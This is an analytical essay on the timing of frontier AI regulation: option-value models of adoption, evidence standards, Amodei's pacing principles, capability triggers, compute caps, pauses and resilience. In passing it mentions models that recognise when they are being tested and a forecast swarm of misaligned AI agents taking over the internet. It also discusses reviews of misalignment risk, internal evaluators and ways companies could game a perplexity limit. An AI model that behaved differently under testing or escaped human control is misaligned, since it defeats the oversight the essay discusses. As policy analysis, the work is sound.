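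### A model in which people learn by using AI

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) changes one assumption, supposing that regulators learn about harms only when people use AI, and learn sooner when more people use it. Under this assumption, regulators learn nothing by delaying adoption. Gans calls learning through use "learning by doing" and learning without adoption "lab learning".

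The model has two periods, and AI brings a known benefit in each. If AI turns out to be harmful, the damage exceeds the benefit. The planner, an imaginary government that wants the best total result, chooses how much adoption to allow at first, then decides again after seeing whether harm has appeared. The table shows the results of Gans's equations for a benefit of 1, damage of 4 and a second period that counts 90 percent as much as the first. Its last three columns give the best initial level of adoption, depending on how likely the planner thinks harm is.

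| How the planner learns | Can it reverse adoption? | 20% chance of harm | 28% chance | 35% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It learns nothing | Yes or no | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| From use | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| From use | No | 69% | 42% | 0% |
| From tests that catch half of harmful systems | Yes | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| From tests that catch half of harmful systems | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the planner can learn from use and reverse its decision, it should adopt AI fully even at a 35 percent chance of harm. It expects to lose 0.4 in the first period, because 1 − 0.35 × 4 = −0.4. But it will then know whether AI is harmful and can continue using it only if it isn't. That option is worth 0.9 × 0.65 × 1, or about 0.59, which is more than the expected loss.

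If the planner can't reverse adoption, the chance to learn from use can justify either less adoption or more. At a 20 percent chance of harm, the planner should hold back about a third of adoption in case bad news arrives. At 28 percent, it should allow some use in order to learn, though it would reject AI if it could learn nothing. The last row reproduces Acemoglu and Lensman's advice. When tests can provide evidence and mistakes are permanent, the planner should wait for the tests and adopt AI afterwards if they find no sign of harm.

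Gans also shows that good defences can reduce the need to experiment, because a government that can limit the damage from a harm gains less from discovering it early. In another paper, Gans concludes that rules applied after the fact, especially making firms pay for damage, often work better than restrictions in advance. Making firms pay works less well for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns.

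Which model is better depends on how people could learn about the danger. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, mentions misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. The employment studies support this, since researchers needed payroll data from firms that had already adopted AI to learn whether those firms would hire fewer 22-year-olds, which no laboratory test could have shown.

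For harms that come before wide adoption, Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption about learning is closer to the truth. Anthropic discovered by testing Claude Mythos Preview that it could write exploits, without waiting for banks or hospitals to use it. If a developer publishes the weights of an AI model like this, nobody can take them back. In that case, both economic models favour some delay unless the chance of harm is very small.

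Their model still fits these harms imperfectly because it limits damage to sectors that use the technology. An AI-assisted attack can hit a hospital that uses no AI, so the delay has to apply to the AI model's release, or to its development and internal use if the danger arises inside the developer.

Learning from real use is still useful because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which may make laboratory results misleading. Giving a new model to a small group of defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, lets them learn from using it while the developer can still withdraw it.

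### What counts as enough evidence

Both models assume that evidence will arrive, but neither specifies who has to produce it. That question is central to a dispute over "evidence-based AI policy". Rishi Bommasani, Arvind Narayanan and 18 other researchers argued for such a policy in *Science* in 2025. They want scientific understanding to inform AI rules, and the rules to help produce evidence faster, for example through more testing before release and more monitoring afterwards.

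In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell agree that evidence is valuable but object to requiring too much of it before regulating. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s tried to postpone regulation by calling for more research. AI companies and their investors could do the same, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has published an essay called "Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst". The evidence is also uneven, because developers control much of it and some harms are easier to measure than others. Casper and colleagues therefore think regulation should first aim to find and study risks, and they list 15 regulatory goals that would help.

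Both camps want laws that produce information, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Bommasani also helped lead, counts modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence, along with harms that have already happened. Under that definition, if a test showed that a model can write exploits, a government could act before anyone was harmed.

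Bommasani and colleagues still differ from Casper and colleagues over what to do when the evidence is unclear. Someone who follows Bommasani's group would probably keep gathering information before restricting anything. Casper's group worries that this would leave the hardest-to-study risks without any rules. Fast AI progress makes that worry more serious, because developers may already be selling the next generation of models when evidence about the current one arrives. Fast progress also makes a restriction based on a hunch more likely to target the wrong thing.

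Scientific agreement takes even longer than individual studies. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, help researchers reach it. The conference meets once a year, and at the rate METR estimates for Anthropic, about two years' worth of progress at the earlier pace would occur between meetings. Such a process could help with questions that change slowly, such as which tests predict real harm, but it would be too slow to judge individual models.

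### Permissionless innovation

The policy analyst Adam Thierer opposes precaution much more broadly. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argues that governments should allow experiments with new technologies by default and deal with problems as they arise, unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm. He warns that a society that bases its policies on worst-case scenarios will miss the greatest benefits of new technology. He points to the commercial internet, which the United States deliberately left lightly regulated in the 1990s. Nobody then could have listed the useful services that a licensing system would have prevented.

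Like Gans's, this argument is strongest for harms that appear gradually and that people can correct. A bad AI office assistant wastes time and money, and its buyers can drop it. Requiring a licence for every such tool would impose costs on thousands of small firms, and the government would learn very little from it.

*How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) applies the idea to current AI. Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, wants permissionless innovation for what he calls "Boring AI" and regulation only for "proven, empirical risks at the frontier". He objects to proposed legislation in Utah and Washington that would make AI companion services remind users, sometimes every hour, that they are talking to an AI. Nobody knows whether the reminders would work, and people who see them constantly may start to ignore more important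 warnings. Frazier also wants laws to include sunset clauses, so that they expire unless legislators renew them.

Sunset clauses are a good idea even for people who favour precaution, because they make an early rule easier to undo. A government that has to act on a guess should have to review it later. The word "proven" in Frazier's rule is harder to accept, because the clearest proof that a model could help one person attack thousands of hospitals would be the attack itself. The rule is reasonable for frontier models only if a convincing test result counts as proof. Thierer's own standard of a compelling case is more flexible.

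### Amodei's argument about timing

In an influential recent argument, Amodei holds that binding rules and a pause would both have been mistakes in 2023 but make sense now. He gives different reasons for each.

The case against early law is that it is likely to be badly designed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a mid-2026 essay, Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a law from that time would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He had seen this at Anthropic, where fixed lists of safety requirements for future models tended to go wrong. Requirements that mattered very little could take up 95 percent of the effort, while some of the biggest risks were not on the list. Such mistakes are harder to fix in a statute than in a company's own list. Anthropic therefore supported laws that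 only required developers to disclose their safety practices and incidents. Amodei now wants mandatory testing, mainly because Mythos Preview showed that the cyber risk was real.

The case against an early pause is that researchers may not yet have models that show the dangerous behaviour they need to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and asks "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show such behaviour, and he thinks researchers could use an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly.

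In terms of option value, Amodei is claiming that nobody would have learned anything during a pause in 2023. In the open-weight model example, waiting without learning was the worst choice, worth even less than publishing at once. If he is right about what researchers could have learned, his conclusion about the pause follows.

AI rules written early can become outdated or miss later risks. The EU's computation threshold, which negotiators agreed on in 2023, was out of date before the Commission could enforce it. Detailed tests written that year would probably have focused on chatbots, because AI agents could not yet break into other companies' systems.

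Amodei's view of the pause is less convincing. As Gans quotes it, the open letter did propose a use for the time, with laboratories and independent experts developing shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit. Amodei could answer that such protocols would have had the same problem as Anthropic's lists. But some useful work did not require dangerous models to study. Governments could have hired evaluators and set up ways to report incidents, and software maintainers could have prepared for many more reports of flaws. NIST's early search for quantum-resistant cryptography shows the value of this kind of head start. Six months is a short time for any of this, though, and governments might not have used it.

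Amodei also has a stake in this argument, because if a pause was pointless until 2026, Anthropic was right to keep building and selling models until then. Frazier praises Amodei's principles but recommends "a healthy degree of skepticism" for this kind of reason. Amodei's stake does not make the argument wrong, but it is a good reason to check it against the views of people who had no commercial stake.

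### The reply that usable evidence comes too late

People who favour precaution can reply that Amodei waited for the kind of evidence that tends to arrive too late. The Rio rule is meant to stop governments from postponing action until a threat is certain. Governments that wait until a danger is visible will still need more time to respond to it.

Amodei's own dates support this reply. He treats Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, as the point at which the risk became undeniable. California's law took 23 months from the first bill, and a law that took that long from the Mythos announcement would arrive in March 2028. But in September 2026 Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If that happened between March and September 2027, the law would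 be 6 to 12 months late. His forecast may be wrong, and a frightened legislature might move faster than California did. Still, if he accepts both the forecast and the usual pace of lawmaking, he should think that preparation ought to have started earlier. He partly concedes this when he writes that current policy is at least a year behind AI's progress.

It was also lucky that the first undeniable danger was in cybersecurity, because defenders could patch their software and Anthropic could give them a head start. Amodei notes that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. If the first clear evidence had been that a widely available model could help someone start a pandemic, the same policy of waiting could have been disastrous. Amodei still advises against designing rules yet for dangers beyond the present ones, although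 he wants to lay the groundwork for a faster response.

In *Radical Optionality*, a proposal from the Institute for Law & AI, Winter and Bullock say governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but build the ability to regulate it, including expert staff, access to information and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They reject both leaving AI to the market and imposing strict precautionary rules. Building that ability takes a long time, they argue, so if governments start only when the risks are unmistakable, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed".

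The proposal to hire and train evaluators answers much of the dispute over timing, because the government can do both without knowing which model will be dangerous. It would cost taxpayers a small amount and barely slow developers down, and it would keep open the option of acting later.

Winter and Bullock go too far when they conclude that virtually anything a government can do to improve the odds will be worth doing. Sunstein criticises this kind of reasoning, and it overlooks that governments have few AI experts, whom a poorly chosen project could take away from a better one. An agency with excellent staff but no legal power to act could only watch a danger arrive, so a government needs some of that power in advance if it will have only a few months' warning.

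Amodei's argument for waiting is stronger for detailed rules than for preparation. Researchers have to understand a particular danger well enough before they can design a test for it. Reporting channels, trained staff and limited emergency powers don't require that understanding, and they take the longest to create after a shock.

### When speed calls for less caution

The same mismatch between fast technology and slow institutions can also be an argument for loosening rules. In fields such as medicine, Amodei is more worried that regulators will block AI's benefits than that they will miss its risks. Drug candidates typically take 7 to 8 years to get through the American or European regulatory process. Regulators designed that process assuming that most candidates don't work and many are unsafe, which has been true so far.

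If AI produces many more drug candidates, regulators could fall behind. Suppose an agency can review 100 candidates a year and AI doubles the number of applications to 200. After five years, 500 candidates would be waiting, or five years of work. Delays would also matter more if the new drugs were better. If a drug would save 10,000 lives a year, approving it two years sooner would save 20,000 people. Amodei has a personal reason to care about delays, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

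He wants agencies to decide now what evidence they would need before replacing some slower tests with AI methods. AI might predict whether a drug is toxic, which could reduce the need to test it on several animal species. Trials might also need fewer participants if researchers could compare patients with a simulated control group. If agencies set the standards in advance, they could adopt a method as soon as it worked instead of spending years deciding how to judge it. Winter and Bullock recommend the same kind of preparation for regulating AI itself.

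Amodei also suggests developing more *surrogate endpoints*, early measurements that stand in for the result patients care about. The risk is that such a measurement can seem reliable before it has been shown to be. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, assuming this would save lives. In 1989, a large trial found that two of the drugs increased deaths. An AI system trained on the old assumption could have made the same mistake faster.

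A person can consistently want more caution about frontier models and less about some drugs. Drug developers can test a medicine on a limited number of volunteers before anyone else takes it, and a regulator can withdraw it if problems appear later. Neither safeguard exists for an open-weight model that helps attackers. Patients with a fatal disease also lose a great deal by waiting, so the case for delay is weaker for them.

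The two policies can even support each other. Faster approval of vaccines and treatments would speed up the response to a biological attack, including one planned with AI's help. A government that kept every medical delay out of caution would leave people exposed to that danger for longer.

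## Choosing measures that can take effect in time

A government that decides to act early could still choose a measure that takes effect only after the danger has arrived. Some measures shorten the time officials need to respond. Others lengthen the warning time, mostly by slowing the growth of AI capability. The rest reduce the damage, which helps even if the response is late.

| Measure | Main effect | What it needs | How soon it can work | How it tends to fail |
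|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reports | Shorter response | A duty to report, and staff who read the reports | Days after an incident | The company doesn't notice the incident, or the rule doesn't cover it |
| Delegated rule-making | Shorter response | A law that lets an agency change the details | Months | The agency lacks experts or hesitates |
| Soft law | Shorter response | Companies willing to sign | Days to weeks | Companies drop it once it becomes costly |
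| Triggers | Shorter response | A measurement that outsiders can check | At once, if the follow-up measure is ready | People disagree about whether the condition has been met |
| Testing before release, with power to block | Shorter response | Good tests, examiners and legal power | Weeks per model, once the system exists | The developer uses the model internally first |
| Pacing | Longer warning | An agreed limit and a way to check it | Weeks if voluntary, years if by law | Rivals don't join, or progress builds up unused |
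| Pauses and bans | Longer warning | Wide agreement and strong enforcement | Years, unless companies stop on their own | Nobody complies, or the definition covers the wrong systems |
| Resilience | Less damage | Money and people in many organisations | Months to years | Defenders adopt it too slowly |

### Responding faster

Incident reports help officials notice breaches, but they may never show that research is speeding up, because that is not an incident. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes that developers also disclose how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate is rough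 because it relies on ratings by the company's own models. Still, a rise that large within six months would give a regulator good reason to ask questions.

Legislators can save time by writing a rule's purpose into law and letting an agency set the details. The EU's AI Act does this with its computation threshold, which the Commission can change. Parliament and the member states normally have three months to object to a change, whereas the Act itself took 39 months.

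Soft law is faster still, and it can make later legislation easier. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) argues that lawmakers can write a workable rule sooner if companies have already built and tested a disclosure process. A voluntary scheme with published results is therefore more useful than a general promise such as the White House Accord.

Testing before release works only if the danger begins at release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic said in August 2026 that it did not plan to release "Model 2", an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos. A rule that applied at release would not have covered Model 2. Brinsa points out that a model can already be helping to build its successor while the public knows only the previous generation. METR's assessors found it useful to know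 when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, and a law could require tests before that date instead.

### A trigger that was hard to read

A trigger is a measurable condition, fixed in advance, that brings a stricter measure into force. Lawmakers or companies can agree on it before anyone is under pressure, so they don't have to start negotiating when the danger appears. It can be difficult to tell whether a trigger has been met, as Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven research shows.

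In February 2026 Anthropic judged the risk from automated research largely by surveying 16 of its staff, because most of its tests of autonomy had become too easy, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before it could do all of the research itself.

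The company's safety policy of July 2026 has a threshold for that possibility. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic reaches the threshold when two conditions hold:

1. Overall capability progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, or the company expects it to be.
2. The cause is plausibly AI automating the research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

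In its August report, Anthropic publicly put the speed-up below the threshold of two but privately allowed that it might be higher. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. METR, whose own figure was 1.97, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In November, almost four months after 15 July, METR concluded that the models Anthropic had on that date had plausibly already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

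Anthropic's public statement and METR's finding can both be correct, because the estimate is too uncertain to show whether the threshold has been crossed. METR's later benchmark estimate of 1.9 had an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the interval keeps the same proportions, it will exclude the threshold of 2 only when the estimate is below about 1.4 or above about 2.5. Between those values, a company could honestly report either that it had probably crossed the threshold or that it had not. A company that waited for clear proof would wait until progress was about two and a half times as fast as before.

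The result also depends on the starting rate. Bot Mutiny notes that METR listed an unusually slow historical rate among the reasons its estimate could be too high. If a fair starting rate were 10 percent higher, 1.97 would fall to 1.79. Someone also has to decide how long a rate must last to count as "sustained".

The second condition is also open to interpretation. If progress has exactly doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration, as METR guessed, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. That meets the condition if AI only has to be the main cause of the doubling, but not if AI has to double progress by itself.

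Anthropic wrote the threshold, holds most of the data and decides whether it has been met. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects leading developers to change or ignore a threshold if they cross it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to act as if they had crossed it when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. If he is right, such thresholds are better than nothing, but a government could not plan around them.

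A government could avoid some of these problems by naming the data, the starting rate and an outside body to make the decision. It could also act as soon as the trigger has plausibly been crossed. With METR's margin of error, a trigger at 2 would take effect at an estimate of about 1.4. This would cause more false alarms, so the first step should be mild, such as letting outside evaluators inspect the company. Stricter steps could follow at higher estimates.

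### The employees' letter and Amodei's five principles

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capability grows without stopping it. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Governments would need such tools before they could slow development, though they could later choose not to use them.

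In September, Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would admit outside evaluators. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law made agreement difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The steps could overlap, and Anthropic committed to the first.

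Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into five principles for legislation:

1. Developers have to assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders test the models and audit the companies.
3. Evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's. They check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains models as well as the finished product.
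4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement. Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.
5. Companies and governments limit the pace of the frontier as a whole.

The plan would also let the government block risky training. The first three principles would mainly shorten the response time, because officials would learn of a danger sooner, while the last two would lengthen the warning time.

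A fixed waiting period between generations of AI models slows progress by a larger fraction as AI gets faster at building AI. Suppose a company needs six months to build each generation and uses each one to build the next. A 90-day wait lengthens the cycle to nine months and cuts the pace by a third. If AI shortened the build time to one month, the same wait would lengthen the cycle to four months and cut the pace by three quarters. However short the build time became, the company could complete only about four cycles a year, or six with a 60-day wait.

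In the earlier example, a danger four doublings away arrived after 12 months at twice the normal speed. If each doubling requires one new model, a 90-day wait per model would delay the danger's arrival to 24 months. A 30-month response would then be 6 months late instead of 18.

The wait would achieve less if a company could use older models to help it start on the next one, and the wait alone would not prevent this. A company might also improve its models in many small steps, none of which counted as "much stronger", so a law would have to define that term.

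Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a weaker version. Michael Parekh's newsletter post *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026), which cites Reuters, says that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. It is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the same example, a 14-day wait would delay the danger only from 12 months to about 14. A company acting alone has a reason to choose the shorter wait, because its rivals need not wait at all.

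### Limits on pretraining loss

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to update them over time. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Pachocki suggested basing the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

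Regulators can monitor loss, but the effect of a limit on it depends on the pace of research. Suppose developers agree not to let loss fall by more than 0.05 until they can monitor their models better. They would take more than two years to reach that limit at OpenAI's rate from 2022 to early 2026, but less than four months at its rate since February 2026.

Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but objected to basing a limit on loss because loss misses much of what makes a model capable and developers can easily manipulate it. A limit would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which, as Lorica notes, has its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. The first objection is clearly right, since a limit set at GPT-4o's loss would have allowed o3, whose capability score was 22 points higher.

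*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) shows how a company could cheat a perplexity limit. A model that never gives any probability to the letter Z would have infinite loss on ordinary text, however capable it was. An auditor would spot that trick, but subtler ones exist. Putting a tenth of a model's probability on nonsense would raise its loss by about 0.105, enough to hide eight months of progress at OpenAI's recent rate. The company could remove the nonsense whenever it used the model.

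A limit also creates an *overhang*, a stock of improvements that researchers have found but not yet used. Someone could steal them, or a company could break the agreement and use them to catch up quickly. gw suggested that OpenAI's jump in early 2026 came from a backlog of unused research. If so, it shows how suddenly a company can put an overhang to use.

Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would help, because an overhang does net harm only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained. They would prefer a limit that also restricted the search for better training methods. They warn that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. In that case, a limit on pretraining alone would not stay effective for long.

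Kaplan would instead treat loss as one part of a fuller system of shared measures, meant to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. The disclosures that Anthropic proposed in September fit this purpose better than loss does. With them, a regulator could see if AI's share of the research was rising while people's ability to oversee it was falling, even if loss hadn't changed.

### Limits on computing power for research

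Another proposal would limit how much of their computing power companies use to improve AI capabilities. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64 percent for this purpose, 19 percent to serve customers and 4 percent for safety and other research. They would move much of the capabilities share to the other two uses. They roughly estimate that capping that share at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly builds ever better AI, by about a year. They think a year would probably not be enough and should be used to arrange more lasting controls.

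To enforce a cap, officials have to know which work counts as improving capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, list requirements for a definition. Limiting the work it covers should slow AI progress substantially, even if companies relabel their projects to avoid it, and experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but then the company could not move computing power to safety research. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up progress.

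Their approach is sensible, and it shows how much preparation pacing needs. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains of pacing that "no one knows what that means". Leicht expects governments to attempt pacing anyway, perhaps after another incident, and fears that they will adopt a flawed version unless someone works out a better one first.

Legislation could take too long even with a good definition. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and may pass an AI bill, though the White House could resist. At California's pace, a bill introduced that month would not bind companies until December 2028. Voluntary pacing that gained a year from January 2027 would cover only about half that period.

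### Pauses and bans

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter also called on governments to step in if developers refused. No major company paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. The letter called for a pause that outsiders could verify, but it had no way to stop one company from gaining when another paused.

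A six-month pause and a year at half speed delay a danger by the same amount. But during the slower year, researchers would keep getting somewhat newer models to study, and companies could adjust the speed as they learned more. Leicht calls it a blunder to halt progress and then resume in a worse position. Amodei also rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. However, a pause is easier to check than a slowdown, since an inspector only has to establish that large training runs have stopped.

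The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. It would outlaw AI far more capable than people and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, argued in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the bill would cover existing systems.

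A ban removes the need to react in time, provided it takes effect before anyone builds the banned system and every capable developer obeys it. A law that applied only to finished superintelligence could come too late, so the list of precursor traits is important. But a list broad enough to give early warning may also cover useful products. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Lawmakers would still have to decide how much AI assistance turns ordinary research into self-improvement. The same question made Anthropic's threshold hard to interpret.

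### Reducing the harm

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm. Their 2025 essay recommends early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to adopt AI. Hospitals could also keep backups that attackers can't reach, and governments could pay maintainers to repair widely used software.

The main advantage of pacing and defences is that nobody has to predict which model will be dangerous or when. Suppose a response comes 18 months after a danger appears, and the danger does $1 billion of damage a month until then, or $18 billion in all. Pacing that delays the danger by six months saves $6 billion, and so do defences that prevent a third of the damage. Together they save $10 billion, because pacing leaves only $12 billion of damage for the defences to reduce. If the danger arrives earlier than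 expected, the defences still prevent a third of the damage.

Resilience has two weaknesses. Organisations are slow to put defences in place, as the backlog of software fixes after Mythos Preview showed. Defences may also be much weaker against a new pandemic, or against AI that escapes human control, than against ordinary cyberattacks. Prevention should therefore get a larger share of the effort against the first two dangers.

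### Objections to pacing

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company was shaping the rules to suit itself (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), one of his reasons is that a proposed safety threshold of 10²⁵ operations is about a hundredth of the computation used for leading models, so smaller developers would have to comply too. If compliance cost $10 million a year, a start-up with $50 million in revenue would lose a fifth of it, while a company with $50 billion would lose 0.02%.

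This is a good reason to raise the threshold or exempt small companies. California's SB 53, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The same argument is weaker against the waiting period, which would most burden the companies with the strongest models. Amodei still wants legislation despite Sacks's arguments, but he hasn't persuaded many others. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

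*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers product liability to an approval system and thinks companies worried about the pace should slow down on their own. Europe's new strict liability rules for products apply from 9 December 2026. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei supporting liability in addition to regulation and saying that obeying an AI law should not shield a company from lawsuits. Amodei also wants states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas. This partly answers the charge of regulatory capture, since a company seeking a lenient regulator would normally ask for the opposite.

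Critics also object that companies would be policing themselves. Amodei agrees that they should not do this, but the evaluators now at Anthropic work there on the company's terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage. Anthropic removed nothing, although they called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

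The November assessment went less smoothly because Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence and dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny adds that METR acknowledged it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. Even honest evaluators can therefore depend too much on the company they are evaluating.

The law could give evaluators a right of access and let them report confidential findings to the government. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But the Federal Reserve's review of the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank found that supervisors had identified problems and had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Evaluators therefore need the backing of an authority that can order a company to stop. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena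 Anthropic in the meantime to see the full evidence.

Competition with China limits how far the United States can slow down alone. If its companies were six months ahead and cut their pace to half that of their Chinese rivals, the lead would disappear in a year. If chip controls also slowed the rivals to 70 percent of their earlier pace, the lead would last 30 months. This explains why Amodei combines pacing with export controls. He believes that the United States has other ways to slow China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and he supports three bills to tighten chip controls. Mowshowitz agrees.

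The calculation assumes that Chinese developers would keep up their pace without newer American models to learn from, and they might not. China also has its own reasons to avoid an AI system that nobody controls. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would fall far short of an agreement on the pace of AI development, but it would help the two countries notice incidents.

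An agreement between competitors may also break antitrust law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce questioned for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

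Antitrust guidance could cover exchanges of safety information fairly soon. A joint limit on how good companies may make their products is legally riskier, because it restricts the competition that antitrust law protects. If legislation imposed the limit on every company, they would not need to agree on one. A company can also slow down on its own, as Anthropic has begun to do.

A pacing agreement won't last if companies can't tell whether their rivals are complying. Larsen and Dean propose that each company log every job on its chips, classify the jobs, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. The auditor would need to look for missing chips as well as mislabelled jobs. If a company under a 15 percent cap hid another 5 percent of its computing power, it would be doing a third more capability research than the cap allowed. Anthropic's decision to drop the check on its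 own computing power suggests that companies won't readily volunteer for such an audit. Some errors may be tolerable, however, because pacing can work even if companies cheat a little.

Pacing would delay some benefits of AI, including medical ones, but people would keep the models they already use. In the example from Larsen and Dean, moving computing power away from capability research raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 percent, so people could use existing models more. Patients who need a discovery that only a future model could make would still wait longer for it. Governments can shorten that wait by exempting narrow medical systems that add little to general AI capability, and by speeding up drug approval.

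### Matching measures to harms

Which measures suit a harm depends on how much warning there is before it occurs. When there is little or no warning, most of the work has to be done in advance.

| Warning | Example | Have ready in advance | Can still start after the first sign | Likely to be too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Widespread loss of office jobs | Surveys of AI use and hiring | Ordinary legislation, retraining, income support | Little, if governments use the time |
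| Short | Cyberattack with a new AI model | Incident reporting, tests with power to block, funds for software repair | Early access for defenders, emergency orders, voluntary pacing | A detailed new statute |
| Short, with weak defences | Biological attack | Screening of DNA orders, vaccine capacity, tests before anyone publishes a model's weights | Limits on access to hosted models | Recalling an open-weight model |
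| None | Failure inside a developer | Embedded evaluators, tests before internal use, a wait before a new model builds the next | Shutting down the system, if people still control it | Rules that apply only at release |
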